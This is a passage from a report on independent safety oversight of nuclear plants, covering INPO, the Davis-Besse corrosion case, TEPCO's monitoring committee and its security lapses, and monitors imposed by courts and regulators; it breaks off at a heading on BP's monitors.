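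The company first writes a mandate for its reviewers, which the chief executive or chair endorses. The mandate should let reviewers go anywhere, speak to anyone and look at anything they need. To put an area off limits, the company must get written approval from someone as senior as the person who endorsed the mandate. Reviewers choose their own subjects, which can include funding decisions and staff cuts that might affect safety. Boeing's safety procedures, by contrast, did not explain how to identify business decisions of this kind.

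Reviewers should not report to the managers whose work they judge. If they cannot resolve a serious concern through the usual channels, they can take it directly to the chief executive or a director. The Safety Directors Forum expects this to be "highly unusual", but the route needs to be set up in advance.

Some companies also ask their reviewers for "concurrence" with a major decision, such as restarting a reactor after maintenance. The reviewer examines the evidence and decides whether it supports the manager's plan. This gives the reviewer a set time to object. The manager must consider the reviewer's view but still makes the decision. Reviewers may offer advice, but anyone who recently took part in a decision should leave its review to a colleague.

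The forum also warns that it is not enough for reviewers to confirm the answers to questions people have already asked. Reviewers must also ask the right questions, which takes technical knowledge as well as independence. The forum recommends that companies study "missed opportunity events", when reviewers could have caught a problem but did not, as happened several times at Davis-Besse.

### How INPO gets utilities to comply

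In March 1979, part of the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. A panel set up by President Jimmy Carter recommended that the industry create a body of its own, which led to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO later traced the accident to problems with equipment, procedures, training and attitudes to safety. Utilities rewrote their emergency procedures and began training operators more extensively on simulators.

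By early 2011 INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Each inspection took five to six weeks. According to a description quoted in NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), an industry blog, the team spent two weeks preparing and analysing plant data, two weeks on site, and a week on internal review before reporting. The teams include staff from other utilities, who know from their own plants where problems tend to go unnoticed.

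INPO gives each plant a confidential rating. It then uses three kinds of pressure on the plants that do badly.

The first is embarrassment in front of other chief executives. They meet several times a year, and they must attend the meeting at which INPO discusses its evaluations. Those with poorly performing plants have to explain the problems and their plans to the others. Jim von Suskil, who was in charge of nuclear oversight at the utility NRG Energy, told Claims Journal that their peers "really challenged" them about what they had done and what results they had seen. Michael Morris, then chief executive of American Electric Power, took INPO more seriously than any other organisation he dealt with, and said that "when the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

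The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad rating can cost a utility money before anything goes wrong.

The third pressure comes from the regulator. Utilities know that if INPO fails to correct a weak plant, the NRC may impose fines or order a shutdown.

Companies do not usually let competitors inspect them, but nuclear utilities accept it because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and government against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, and nuclear officials similarly told Claims Journal that the industry would "sink or swim" together. Many utilities also served separate regions, so they lost little by sharing what they knew about running a reactor.

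The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a presidential commission, recommended a body like INPO for the oil industry. INPO's chief executive, Jim Ellis, and its former head Zack Pate told the commission that self-regulation had transformed the nuclear industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Neither man was neutral, and the NRC had tightened its own rules over the same period, so it is difficult to tell how much INPO contributed to the improvement in industry-wide safety statistics. The commission did not think peer pressure was sufficient, and its chapter *Safety is not proprietary* also called for more effective government oversight.

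#### The objection to secrecy

INPO does not publish its ratings or inspection reports. Its defenders argue that this confidentiality makes the system work, because plant staff speak more openly to inspectors if their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and inspectors can be blunter in return.

But people who live near a plant cannot find out whether INPO considers it one of the worst in the country. Outsiders also cannot check whether INPO was too lenient or whether a utility ignored its advice. In the 1980s a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for its copies of INPO reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and in confidence.

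The argument that confidentiality protects candour is reasonable for interview notes and draft findings, but much weaker for the rating itself, because a single number would not reveal what any employee had told the inspectors. Utilities would probably fight harder over a public rating, and inspectors might be pressured to rate generously, but utilities already have a reason to fight over the rating because it affects their insurance costs.

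### Davis-Besse

The cooling water in a reactor like Davis-Besse's contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. At Davis-Besse, a long crack opened in one nozzle, water leaked out, and the acid corroded the steel around the nozzle.

On 5 March 2002, while the plant was shut for refuelling, workers repairing the nozzle noticed that it had tipped over and found a hole about the size of a football beside it. According to NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the corrosion had gone through 6.63 inches of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed for the purpose, held in the reactor's high-pressure water. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water. Nobody was hurt, but GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress,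 called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

#### The signs of a leak

The plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), had plenty of clues. In 1998 boric acid corroded the fasteners on a valve, dissolving one steel nut and nearly all of another. Staff concluded that they should have recognised red or brown deposits as a sign of serious corrosion. A Davis-Besse engineer presented this lesson at an industry workshop in May 2001, when the lid of the plant's own reactor had already been corroding for some time.

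There was also rust in the air inside the reactor building. Radiation monitors there drew air through filters, which staff normally replaced once a month but at times had to replace every day or two. FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002) describes what happened next. In July 1999 staff found iron oxide in the filters and attributed it to Magnaflux, a material inspectors use to find cracks in metal. They did not consider the reactor lid as a source. In August they installed four more air filters to remove the rust. In November an outside laboratory concluded that the particles probably came from a steam leak.

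During the refuelling shutdown in spring 2000, staff found large deposits of boric acid on the lid, which had flowed through the small openings at its base. They began to wash the deposits off, but the cleaning equipment was removed after one day without anyone consulting the engineer in charge of the job. The lid went back on the reactor on schedule, although some managers knew it was still partly covered in boric acid.

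#### What each layer did

Quality assurance staff gave one good warning, in 1999, when they told senior managers that the plant's investigations into the causes of problems were poor, that the same problems kept returning and that nobody was tracking the trends. Lew Myers, FENOC's chief operating officer, said of the response at a public meeting in August 2002, "As a senior team we didn't do much with that" (NRC, 2002). In 2000, however, quality assurance reported that plant staff had cleaned the lid thoroughly. Myers said the auditor had obviously never really gone to look.

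The plant also once had an independent safety engineering group. In 1990, engineers first proposed cutting large access openings in the structure around the lid so that staff could inspect and clean it properly. Managers cancelled the project, revived it in 1994 and then postponed it at least 11 times, mainly because of the cost. Shortly before the 2000 shutdown, they asked the independent group whether they could delay the work for two more refuelling cycles. The group was uneasy and asked whether it could be done sooner, but eventually agreed to the delay. This review closely resembled the British practice of asking reviewers for concurrence, and it failed because the reviewers gave way.

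FENOC's nuclear review board, its offsite committee, came closer than most to the truth. In July 1999 staff told the board that the air coolers would need cleaning less often as the level of Magnaflux fell. This explanation was wrong, but the board could do little to test it from a meeting room. By 2001 the board had correctly concluded that the boric acid clogging the coolers came from an active leak in the reactor's cooling system, but the plant kept running until February 2002.

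The board had also never been at the plant when it could have seen the damage. Staff could look closely at the lid only during refuelling shutdowns, and Myers said the board did not normally visit then because the plant was too busy. He thought this was common in the industry. FENOC hired an outside assessor, Darrell Eisenhut, to examine the board's work, and began to consider having members watch staff inspections during shutdowns.

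INPO's reports are confidential, so it is harder to establish what its inspectors had seen. The NRC task force found that some outside reviews had noted the plant's long history of leaks and the corroded valve, but that none had connected the symptoms. Residents of northern Ohio could not find out whether INPO's inspectors had connected them.

The NRC also did badly. It knew of tests in which boric acid from a leaking nozzle corroded steel at up to four inches a year, but few of its staff knew the results. Its senior inspector at the plant learned of the deposits on the lid at the start of the 2000 shutdown and did not tell his supervisor. The regional office was concentrating on other plants that seemed in more trouble, according to the NRC's summary (NRC 2002).

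The last chance came in the autumn of 2001, when the NRC asked operators to inspect their nozzles by 31 December because other plants of the same design had found dangerous cracks. FENOC wanted to wait for its spring refuelling. The NRC prepared an order to shut the plant down, but then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002.

#### Why so many layers failed together

Most of these groups had accepted the same theory, that water leaking onto the hot lid should boil away and leave dry crystals of boric acid, which do little harm to steel. In 1993 the industry and the NRC had agreed that visual inspections would reveal any leak long before it caused serious corrosion. Each new reviewer could apply the theory to the deposits and conclude that they were untidy but not dangerous. The Nuclear Engineering International account of the NRC's response to FENOC records a harsher judgement, that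 the company had been in "complete denial" and had behaved as if such cracking "can't happen".

Budget cuts and bonuses also contributed. Between 1991 and 2001, the engineering part of the plant's operating and maintenance budget fell by almost 60 percent after inflation, and the number of engineers fell from 218 to 123. More than half of the engineers responsible for particular systems had less than three years' experience in that role. The engineer who coordinated the boric acid programme also looked after several major cooling systems. FENOC found that bonuses at senior levels rewarded production more than safety.

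The failure at Davis-Besse differed from the one at Texas City, where warnings got lost or softened on the way to BP's board. Many people at several levels of Davis-Besse saw the evidence, as did outsiders. More reviewers would have helped only if one of them had doubted the plant's explanation and insisted on seeing the bare metal. An offsite committee is a good place for such a person, because experts from other plants have less reason to accept local explanations. But the committee has to look at equipment as well as presentations, and someone has to be required to respond to it.

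#### What changed afterwards

FENOC agreed to keep the plant shut until it had replaced the lid and changed the safety culture. The NRC fined the company more than $5 million, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. FENOC replaced senior managers, appointed a vice president for oversight and planned to give safety more weight when setting bonuses. It also gave Davis-Besse an engineering review board like those at its other two plants. Myers said the board at one or both of those plants had been improving engineering work since about 1996.

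A restart panel of industry experts, with one member from the local community, advised the company on whether the plant was ready. Myers said he would not propose a restart until the company was confident the improvements would last.

FENOC also asked managers from 21 parts of the site to rate safety culture in their own areas, and at first it averaged their scores. NRC inspectors objected that an average could hide a serious weakness in one department behind minor strengths elsewhere. At BP, merging the refineries' reports had similarly obscured Texas City's accidents. FENOC switched to discussing each rating on its merits.

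NRC (2004) concluded that the changes had improved the safety culture overall. But in a November 2003 survey, several important departments answered some questions more negatively than they had in March. The agency refused to close that item on its restart checklist until it understood why. The plant restarted in March 2004, but the NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that FENOC had dealt with the organisational problems behind the accident.

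The NRC's task force made 51 recommendations to its own agency, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. But GAO found in 2004 that some of the weaknesses in NRC programmes that had contributed to the incident remained. INPO responded with safety culture principles, in which it asks directors to visit plants, says senior executives and board members should hear the results of oversight, and warns against relying on a few performance figures. The principles are sensible, but nobody outside the industry can see how strictly INPO applies them.

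Ordinary oversight proved inadequate at Millstone in Connecticut as well as at Davis-Besse. In 1996, the NRC ordered Millstone's owner to accept oversight by a third party.

### A committee that meets in public

California's Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee avoids much of the secrecy. It reviews the state's last operating nuclear plant, which belongs to the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. The committee grew out of a 1988 settlement over how much customers would pay for the plant. The governor, the state attorney general and the chair of the California Energy Commission each appoint one of its three members. The members visit the plant, question its managers at public meetings and publish their findings.

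The utility therefore cannot choose friendly reviewers, dismiss difficult ones or withhold an unfavorable report. If a committee like this had noted an active leak at Davis-Besse in 2001, residents and reporters could have asked at the next meeting what the company had done about it.

The committee cannot order a shutdown, and its three members cannot cover a whole plant in depth. Staff may be more guarded if they know their answers could become public, and politicians may choose members for reasons other than expertise. The members could also have accepted the prevailing theory about dry boric acid, as the NRC's experts did. The committee works best alongside private review, with the private reviewers hearing about problems in confidence and the committee making sure that somebody outside the company hears about the serious ones.

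### The 2016 proposal to scale committees down

In 2016 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, proposed scaling back the offsite committee. Its *Streamlined Use of Off-Site Review Committee* was one of a series of "efficiency bulletins" that the industry wrote while its plants were struggling to compete with cheap natural gas. Utilities would first remove the committee from their licence requirements, then reduce it over two more phases to what they needed to meet INPO's standard for independent oversight of a nuclear company.

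The institute said this would let utilities better plan and target the committee's work while still getting an accurate picture of each plant. A companion bulletin, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Optimized Corporate Oversight and Assessment*, aimed to remove duplicate reviews by head offices and plants.

A committee that must have a quorum and read every licence change may spend its limited time on paperwork that other people have already checked. Davis-Besse had plenty of overlapping reviews but no outsider standing next to the reactor during a shutdown. A smaller committee that could choose its subjects might have been more useful.

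The danger lies mainly in the first phase. While a licence requires the committee, the utility needs the NRC's approval to weaken it. NRC's *Application for amends to Licenses DPR-32 & DPR-37* (2018) records that one utility had to apply just to move offsite review from one internal group to another. Without the licence requirement, the main outside check on the committee is INPO, which works confidentially and depends on the same utilities that want to save money. A utility short of money could then cut its committee and its engineers at the same time, and the public might never know.

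The industry had asked for similar freedom before. In the 1990s utilities needed the NRC's approval for any change to their quality assurance programmes that reduced their commitments. The Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned for a looser test, according to the Federal Register (1999). Under its proposal, a utility would have needed approval only if the change affected the technical conditions of the licence or raised a safety question the NRC had not reviewed.

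It is unclear how many utilities followed the 2016 bulletin, or how far they went. At least some kept substantial committees. The Tennessee Valley Authority's review board still had a separate subcommittee for maintenance in 2025, which suggests that the utility had not cut the board to the minimum.

*Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, recommends abolishing the NRC's regional offices to make oversight more consistent and efficient. The Davis-Besse case can be used to argue for or against this. The regional office missed the problem because it was preoccupied with other plants, and a national office might have allocated inspectors better. But a national office could be distracted in the same way, and it would be further from the plants.

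### Restarting plants

Several American utilities now want to reopen closed reactors. These plants need outside review more than most, because equipment has stood idle, experienced staff have left and owners are eager to start earning money.

Palisades has a three-member nuclear safety review board. Its chair, Michael Rencheck, ran Bruce Power, a Canadian nuclear operator, until 2024 and remained its executive vice chairman until June 2026. Joel Gebbie was the chief nuclear officer of American Electric Power. Edward Callan held senior jobs at several plants, including four years in charge of Three Mile Island, where the undamaged reactor ran until 2019. All three know how to run a nuclear plant, and none comes from a regulator, a university or a public interest group. A board like this should be good at spotting poor maintenance or weak training. It may be less likely to question a belief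 the whole industry shares, which was the problem at Davis-Besse.

Callan also advises the startup review boards at the Crane Clean Energy Center, the new name for the surviving reactor at Three Mile Island. He was interim vice president there in 2025, according to Holtec International. His knowledge of the plant is valuable, but the British guidance would require someone else to review any decision he had recently helped make there.

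## TEPCO's reform plan and outside monitoring committee

TEPCO also sought advice from experienced outsiders when it wanted to restart reactors. From 2012 to 2026, a committee chaired by Dale Klein, a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, advised TEPCO's board on its reforms after the Fukushima accident. The committee's assessments were mostly favourable. But in 2021 Japan's regulator barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures that had gone on for years, and more lapses came to light there from November 2025.

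### The reforms before Fukushima

TEPCO had already tried to reform itself once, after a 2002 scandal over inspection data the company had falsified, including data on the steel shrouds around its reactor cores. Under a programme called Nuclear Renaissance, managers and supervisors took courses in communication and in improving work processes, and groups of staff tried to standardise work across TEPCO's three nuclear plants.

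TEPCO later concluded that this programme had achieved some results, but not enough. Kawano (2016), in *Progress in TEPCO's Nuclear Safety Reform*, gives three reasons. TEPCO believed its plants were already safe, so it did not see the scandal as a sign that its safety culture was getting worse. It blamed middle managers and the plants, so it planned no specific reform for the senior nuclear executives. It also left responsibilities unclear, even in normal operation.

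Meanwhile, the executives wanted more electricity. The scandal and a 2007 earthquake had cut the plants' capacity factor, which is their output as a share of the maximum possible. TEPCO began ranking work partly by whether it would prevent a long shutdown. It postponed or dropped measures whose benefits were hard to quantify, such as making battery rooms watertight. Yet according to Kawano, all the senior nuclear executives considered safety the top priority.

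### The 2013 reform plan

In September 2012 TEPCO set up a task force under its president to reform the nuclear division, and a Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee to watch over the task force. The Nuclear Safety Reform Plan followed in March 2013, with six measures:

1. Start the reform with senior management.
2. Give management more oversight and support.
3. Get better at proposing defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that do not all fail together.
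4. Communicate better about risk.
5. Reorganise the emergency response at the plants and head office.
6. Reorganise the plants' normal work, and have TEPCO's own staff do more of the technical tasks.

The first measure corrected the most obvious mistake of 2002. For the second, TEPCO created an internal Nuclear Safety Oversight Office.

One later case suggests that TEPCO had become better at handling warnings. On 21 April 2020 the Japanese government published a simulation showing that a tsunami might overtop the sea wall TEPCO was building at Fukushima Daiichi. The executive in charge of decommissioning heard about it the next day, and the president within a week, according to TEPCO's slides on its reforms, *原子力安全改革の取り組み状況* (2022). By the end of April the company had decided to buy more emergency equipment and hold more training, and it began building another sea wall the following financial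 year. In 2008, by contrast, senior managers had responded to their own engineers' tsunami estimate by asking for more study. The comparison is somewhat favorable to TEPCO, because the company chose the example and a published government forecast is harder to ignore than an internal one.

### How the committee worked

TEPCO's board created the committee as its own advisory body. TEPCO's *New Framework for the Nuclear Reform*, a one-page diagram from September 2012, lists its members as several nuclear experts from Japan and abroad, one expert in investigations, and Kazuhiko Shimokobe, then TEPCO's chairman. Shimokobe could take the committee's advice straight to the other directors, but his presence made the committee less independent of the company. By 2017 it had five members, including its deputy chair, Barbara Judge, a former head of the UK Atomic Energy Authority.

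The committee got much of its information from TEPCO, which wrote quarterly progress reports, assessed its own safety culture and sent executives to present the results. Committee members also visited plants and could commission reviews.

The monitoring committee met less often than TEPCO had planned. It was going to meet every two months, according to Eco-Business' *TEPCO established in-house groups for nuclear reform*. It held its fourth meeting in July 2013 and its twelfth in January 2017, according to the announcements listed in TEPCO's *Nuclear Reform*, so meetings in that period averaged about five months apart. Later, more than a year passed between the January 2019 and February 2020 meetings.

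TEPCO published papers from the committee's meetings and some of its findings, so outsiders learned more about its work than they can about Boeing's safety committee or INPO's inspections. But the committee could only advise. It could not stop work or prevent a restart, and only the board could make executives follow its advice.

### The verdicts of 2017 and 2020

In September 2015 TEPCO gave the committee a draft assessment of its own progress. The committee reviewed it with help from Randall Edington, a former chief nuclear officer of an American utility. It concluded that the principles of the reform "have been embedded in the organization", according to World Nuclear News' *Advisory committee reports on Tepco's self-assessment*. It praised managers' emphasis on safety and the effectiveness of the Nuclear Safety Oversight Office. It also told TEPCO to train managers better, improve internal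 communication about safety and extend its safety culture to contractors. Judge warned the company against complacency.

In February 2020 the committee again praised TEPCO, saying it had assessed itself more strictly and made major progress in governance, according to the industry association JAIF. Klein had visited Kashiwazaki-Kariwa two months earlier and thought highly of its safety measures. He told reporters that the committee wanted to know whether TEPCO could recognise problems on its own.

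### A borrowed card and broken detectors

On 20 September 2020 an operator at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa could not find his ID card and did not want to be late. He took a colleague's card from an unlocked locker, lied about his identity at several gates and had his biometric data re-registered under the colleague's name. Then he walked into the main control room. A TEPCO guard and a contractor's guard noticed that he did not look like the photograph, but neither stopped him.

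TEPCO discovered what he had done the next day and told the regulator. TEPCO's *Summary of the Improvement Action Report on Unauthorized ID Card Use* (2021) found that identity checks at the gates produced errors almost daily, so another error did not seem unusual. Some of the contractor's guards were reluctant to challenge TEPCO employees, who they said had complained about them in the past. The company concluded that the deepest cause was a belief that its own staff could not be a threat.

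The second failure was more serious. In January 2021 a contractor accidentally damaged equipment for detecting intruders. The regulator asked about similar equipment elsewhere on the site and learned that TEPCO had left many broken detectors unrepaired for long periods. Staff thought this was acceptable as long as guards watched the area another way, such as by camera, but the regulator found these substitutes inadequate.

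Repairs had begun to slow in the 2016 financial year, after TEPCO decided to save money on leases. A specialist contractor, Japan Nuclear Security System, had leased the detectors to the plant and maintained them. TEPCO began replacing the leased equipment with its own, and its annual lease payments at the plant fell from about 1.34 billion yen to 130 million in five years. In 2019 it also reduced the maintenance contract, and the contractor cut its team at the plant from six people to three. Each of TEPCO's two Fukushima plants had five, although detectors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa failed 2.6 times as often as those at Fukushima Daini. Technicians now had to come from Tokyo, so staff tended to wait until several detectors had failed before calling them.

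#### Who knew

Like the warnings at BP's Texas City refinery, most of the warnings about the detectors did not reach the top of the company. Some of TEPCO's guards doubted that they could monitor so many screens properly, but the plant's security group did not listen to them. Staff from other TEPCO plants had pointed out slow repairs as early as the 2015 financial year. Internal auditors reported the delays two years later but did not recommend faster repairs, and the next year's audit did not follow up. The regulator told all nuclear operators at joint meetings that they must maintain such equipment and give security enough resources, but TEPCO's security managers kept these comments among themselves.

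One warning went higher, when the contractor told the head of TEPCO's nuclear division that changing the contracts could harm the quality of the equipment. He told the contractor to discuss it with the plant. TEPCO later acknowledged that he could have prevented the failures. The company found no report that would have alerted the president, who heard about nuclear security roughly once a year and was told nothing about the detectors.

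TEPCO had also notified the regulator of each failure by email or fax and sent it a written report every month. When the regulator raised no objection, the plant's staff assumed it approved.

#### The order

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority rates such failures green, white, yellow or red, from least to most serious. It rated the borrowed card white and the broken detectors red. On 14 April 2021 it ordered TEPCO not to move nuclear fuel at the plant, which prevented the company from loading fuel into a reactor and running it. The authority's *FY 2021 Annual Report* describes the state of safety and security work at the plant as a long-term or serious deterioration.

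The Nuclear Regulation Authority set three conditions for lifting the order, according to its *FY 2022 Annual Report*. TEPCO had to provide strong protection for nuclear material, establish a routine for finding and fixing its own problems, and show that the improvements would last. Inspectors spent 4,268 person-hours on extra inspections before the regulator ended the restrictions in December 2023.

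The order gave TEPCO a much stronger reason to act than any of the earlier advice. By September 2021, staff were restoring every failed detector at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa within a day. Apparently they could have repaired the equipment quickly all along if TEPCO had been willing to pay for the people and spare parts.

### Whether security was the committee's business

None of the six measures in the reform plan mentioned security. After the failures, TEPCO chose a new independent review committee under a former prosecutor, rather than Klein's committee, to lead the outside investigation. The new committee interviewed 29 people, surveyed about 4,000 and had access to all security information (TEPCO, 2021). In December, TEPCO created a third group to check whether the improvements were working (TEPCO, *Establishment of an Expert Nuclear Security Assessment Committee*, 2021). This suggests that TEPCO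 had not expected the monitoring committee to examine security in detail.

But TEPCO later claimed a wider role for the committee. *International Observers and Nuclear Safety at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa*, a TEPCO web page promoting the plant, credits the committee with 13 years of assessing the plant's "security and safety". The committee also took up the failures once they were public. The March 2022 slides, which TEPCO evidently prepared for this committee, mention the committee's plan to examine how TEPCO had investigated the failures. They also quote remarks added in March 2021 that urged TEPCO to remember that people make mistakes and to make sure everyone knew their responsibilities.

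The committee could hardly have known about every broken detector, because such details are secret. It had a better chance of noticing the habits behind the failures, which are ordinary subjects for a review of safety culture. Guards did not feel able to challenge employees, managers rarely visited the security post, and the security group dismissed criticism. The committee had even told TEPCO in 2017 to pay more attention to contractors.

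The monitoring committee had less excuse for missing another problem, which emerged in January 2021 and did not involve secrecy. On 12 January, TEPCO announced that it had finished the safety work on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's unit 7, but 15 days later it found that some of the work was unfinished. A wider check found 89 places with unfinished work, including missing fire detectors and wall openings that nobody had sealed against flooding. TEPCO thought the causes of the security failures applied here as well: people underestimated risks, managers did not know what was happening on site, and the organisation was bad at correcting itself.

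The 2022 slides also describe how the reforms themselves had contributed to TEPCO's problems. After each scandal, the company added new rules without adding the people or skills to carry them out. Staff did just enough to comply, neglected work that seemed less important and came to feel that speaking up was pointless. Then something else went wrong and TEPCO added more rules. The company proposed to abolish or simplify the rules that did little for safety. BP's refineries had also received more initiatives from head office than they could handle.

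### The restart review of May 2024

After the fuel order was lifted, Klein commissioned a review of whether unit 7 was ready to restart. Charles Casto, a committee member who had also worked for the US regulator, led a team of four. They spent five days at the plant, interviewed staff, inspected equipment and watched operators practise responding to an accident on a simulator.

The Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee's *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Station Unit 7 Restart Preparations Status Report* (2024) found no nuclear safety concerns, a healthy safety culture and "exemplary" maintenance. About 40 percent of the operators had never run a working reactor, because the plant had been shut for so long, but TEPCO had trained them on simulators and sent them to work at other power stations.

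The team's criticisms were mostly small. It noticed some problems with taped signs. It also saw operators depart from the required procedure while reviewing their performance on the simulator. Their managers let them continue because the discussion was useful, but the reviewers thought it would have been better to stop. This minor incident resembled the larger failures at the plant, where people had often accepted departures from the rules because they seemed harmless.

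Security specialists on an International Atomic Energy Agency mission had visited the plant a few weeks earlier. They commended the managers' efforts to build a stronger security culture, but recommended further work on insider threats, enforcement of internal rules, maintenance plans and false alarms. The committee's review focused on safety and operations. On security, the committee said only that TEPCO had developed ways to keep improving after the security failures.

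The review was useful because experienced outsiders can judge operators and equipment reasonably well in five days, but they are less likely to find a fault that staff have stopped reporting. Casto was also judging reforms that his own committee had advised on for years. TEPCO then used the findings to reassure the public, on a web page that also carried compliments from the British and American ambassadors.

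### The committee's last month

Unit 6 restarted first, passed its final inspection before commercial operation on 16 April 2026, and was running in November. Yamaguchi (2026) reported on the restart for the Associated Press in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*.

On 27 August 2026 TEPCO's board voted to disband the monitoring committee at the end of September. TEPCO's *Disbandment of the Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee* (2026) says this was because the committee "has fulfilled its objectives and role". The Japanese version, *原子力改革監視委員会の廃止について* (2026), says more cautiously that the committee had "largely" achieved them.

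The temporary committee had lasted fourteen years, and the reactor it had helped prepare for was not even the first to restart, but TEPCO's board chose a poor time to end the committee. A week before the vote, the regulator had published details of another security lapse at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and it was still carrying out extra inspections over an earlier one. The board could end the committee without anyone's permission. California's Diablo Canyon committee can continue through such a period because the utility does not control it.

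### The security lapses of 2025 and 2026

Four security cases at TEPCO came to light between November 2025 and October 2026, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, which drew on prefecture and regulator documents (*柏崎刈羽原発で同僚のIDカード使い退域、新潟県が東電に要請 ゲート不具合は2016年頃から*, 2026).

In the first case, a head office employee who had been a deputy manager for nuclear security copied confidential documents without permission. The employee took some home after changing jobs and photographed parts of them with a company phone. The regulator rated this white and began extra inspections in March 2026. When TEPCO looked for similar cases, it found confidential files in shared folders at head office and at all three of its nuclear plants. This became the second case, disclosed in July. By then nobody had found evidence of a leak from these files.

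The third case again involved an ID card and the control room. On 18 February 2026 an operator took off his jacket, and his card came off with it. He walked into the exit gate and could not get out. A colleague who had already left used his own card to free him. The gate should have refused the colleague's card, but it had a fault that TEPCO had known how to detect for years. The same fault had been common at the plant's security gates since about 2016. The lease that covered maintenance ended in 2018, and the manufacturer stopped repairing parts in 2020. TEPCO had no definite plan to replace the system and kept it running with spares and parts from other equipment. Most faults cleared by themselves within minutes, and staff often left the gate in use.

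In the fourth case, disclosed in October, an employee whose background clearance had expired entered the protected area 15 times. Someone had typed in the wrong expiry date, and no procedure required a second person to check it. A contract worker spotted the error when TEPCO checked its records after another nuclear operator reported a similar mistake. The regulator rated both this case and the gate case green.

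Residents find it hard to judge such cases for themselves because TEPCO describes security faults only in outline, and only after it has dealt with them. Its *核物質防護に関する不適合情報* (2026), for example, lists a corroded security door that staff had found the previous August.

### A common cause?

On 19 November 2026, Niigata Prefecture, where the plant is located, asked TEPCO to find out what in its organisation kept causing these lapses. It also asked the regulator to respond strictly.

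Shinsuke Yamanaka, who chairs the regulator, had said the day before that he was slightly concerned by the number of green ratings, but saw no common cause behind the cases and no link to the red rating of 2021. He had earlier said that the two ID card incidents were on quite different levels. In 2020 an operator used a false identity to get in and went to work, whereas the two operators in 2026 realised at once that they had broken the rules and told their shift supervisor and a guard.

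Yamanaka is right about the operators. They reported promptly, which is an improvement on 2020, and mistyping a date has little in common with photographing secret documents. But the gate problem looks very similar to the detector problem. In both cases a lease ended, old equipment kept failing, and staff accepted a makeshift arrangement instead of a repair. Both problems began in about 2016. The gate fault then continued through two and a half years of extra inspections and the committee's restart review, which is hard to reconcile with the regulator's requirement that TEPCO find and fix its own problems.

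The prefecture therefore has a good case for an investigation, even if only some of the lapses are connected. Yamanaka has not ruled one out, saying the regulator would discuss links between the cases when it finishes the extra inspections over the documents, which were still going on in mid-November.

Unit 7 will be delayed further by a defect in a facility meant to keep units 6 and 7 under control after a terrorist attack. TEPCO revised the facility's construction schedule on 26 November because some of the concrete in its main structures had set unevenly, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発のテロ対策施設、工事工程を見直しへ コンクリートに不均一な仕上がり* (2026). Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) puts the delay to unit 7 at more than a year. TEPCO disclosed this defect while the facility was still under construction, whereas in January 2021 it had declared unit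 7's safety work complete before finding out that it was not.

### Falsified data at Chubu Electric

Another Japanese utility, Chubu Electric, recently had a scandal closer to TEPCO's 2002 one. For years it gave the regulator manipulated earthquake data for two reactors at its Hamaoka plant to meet the requirements for restarting them. The plant is on a stretch of coast where experts expect a very large earthquake.

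Chubu Electric's top management had made an early reactor restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team working on the permit for taking so long. An outside panel thought this might have pushed the team into falsifying earthquake safety data, but did not link the president or the chairperson directly to the falsification, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data*. TEPCO's executives had put similar pressure on their nuclear division to raise output before Fukushima.

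A whistleblower exposed the manipulation. The regulator suspended its review of the reactors in December 2025. In September 2026 Chubu withdrew its applications, and both leaders announced they would resign. TEPCO's reforms after 2002 had not extended to its senior nuclear executives.

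## Monitors imposed by courts, prosecutors and regulators

TEPCO's board voted to end its monitoring committee while Japan's regulator was still investigating security lapses at the company. A company cannot vote to remove a monitor that a court, prosecutor or regulator has required it to accept. BP and Boeing had to take on outsiders to settle criminal cases. The Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut also had to take on outsiders in 1996, after its managers had repeatedly mistreated employees who raised safety concerns.

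### How an imposed monitor differs from a hired reviewer

Imposed monitors get their authority from a criminal sentence, a settlement with prosecutors or a regulator's order, unlike Duane Wilson, whose authority at BP's refineries came from the BP board that chose him and received his reports. The company pays the monitor and may propose candidates, but the government usually has to approve the choice. The sentence, settlement or order also gives the monitor access to sites, staff and records. The monitor reports to the government as well as the company, so managers cannot keep bad findings from the government.

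A monitor serves for a fixed number of years or until the court, prosecutor or regulator is satisfied. A company that obstructs the monitor may have its probation revoked, its criminal charge revived or its shutdown extended.

Most imposed monitors can still only recommend changes, as Wilson did. Their influence depends on what the government will do if the company refuses. Companies also have some say in the terms, because prosecutors usually negotiate them rather than risk losing at trial.

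### BP's monitors and auditors

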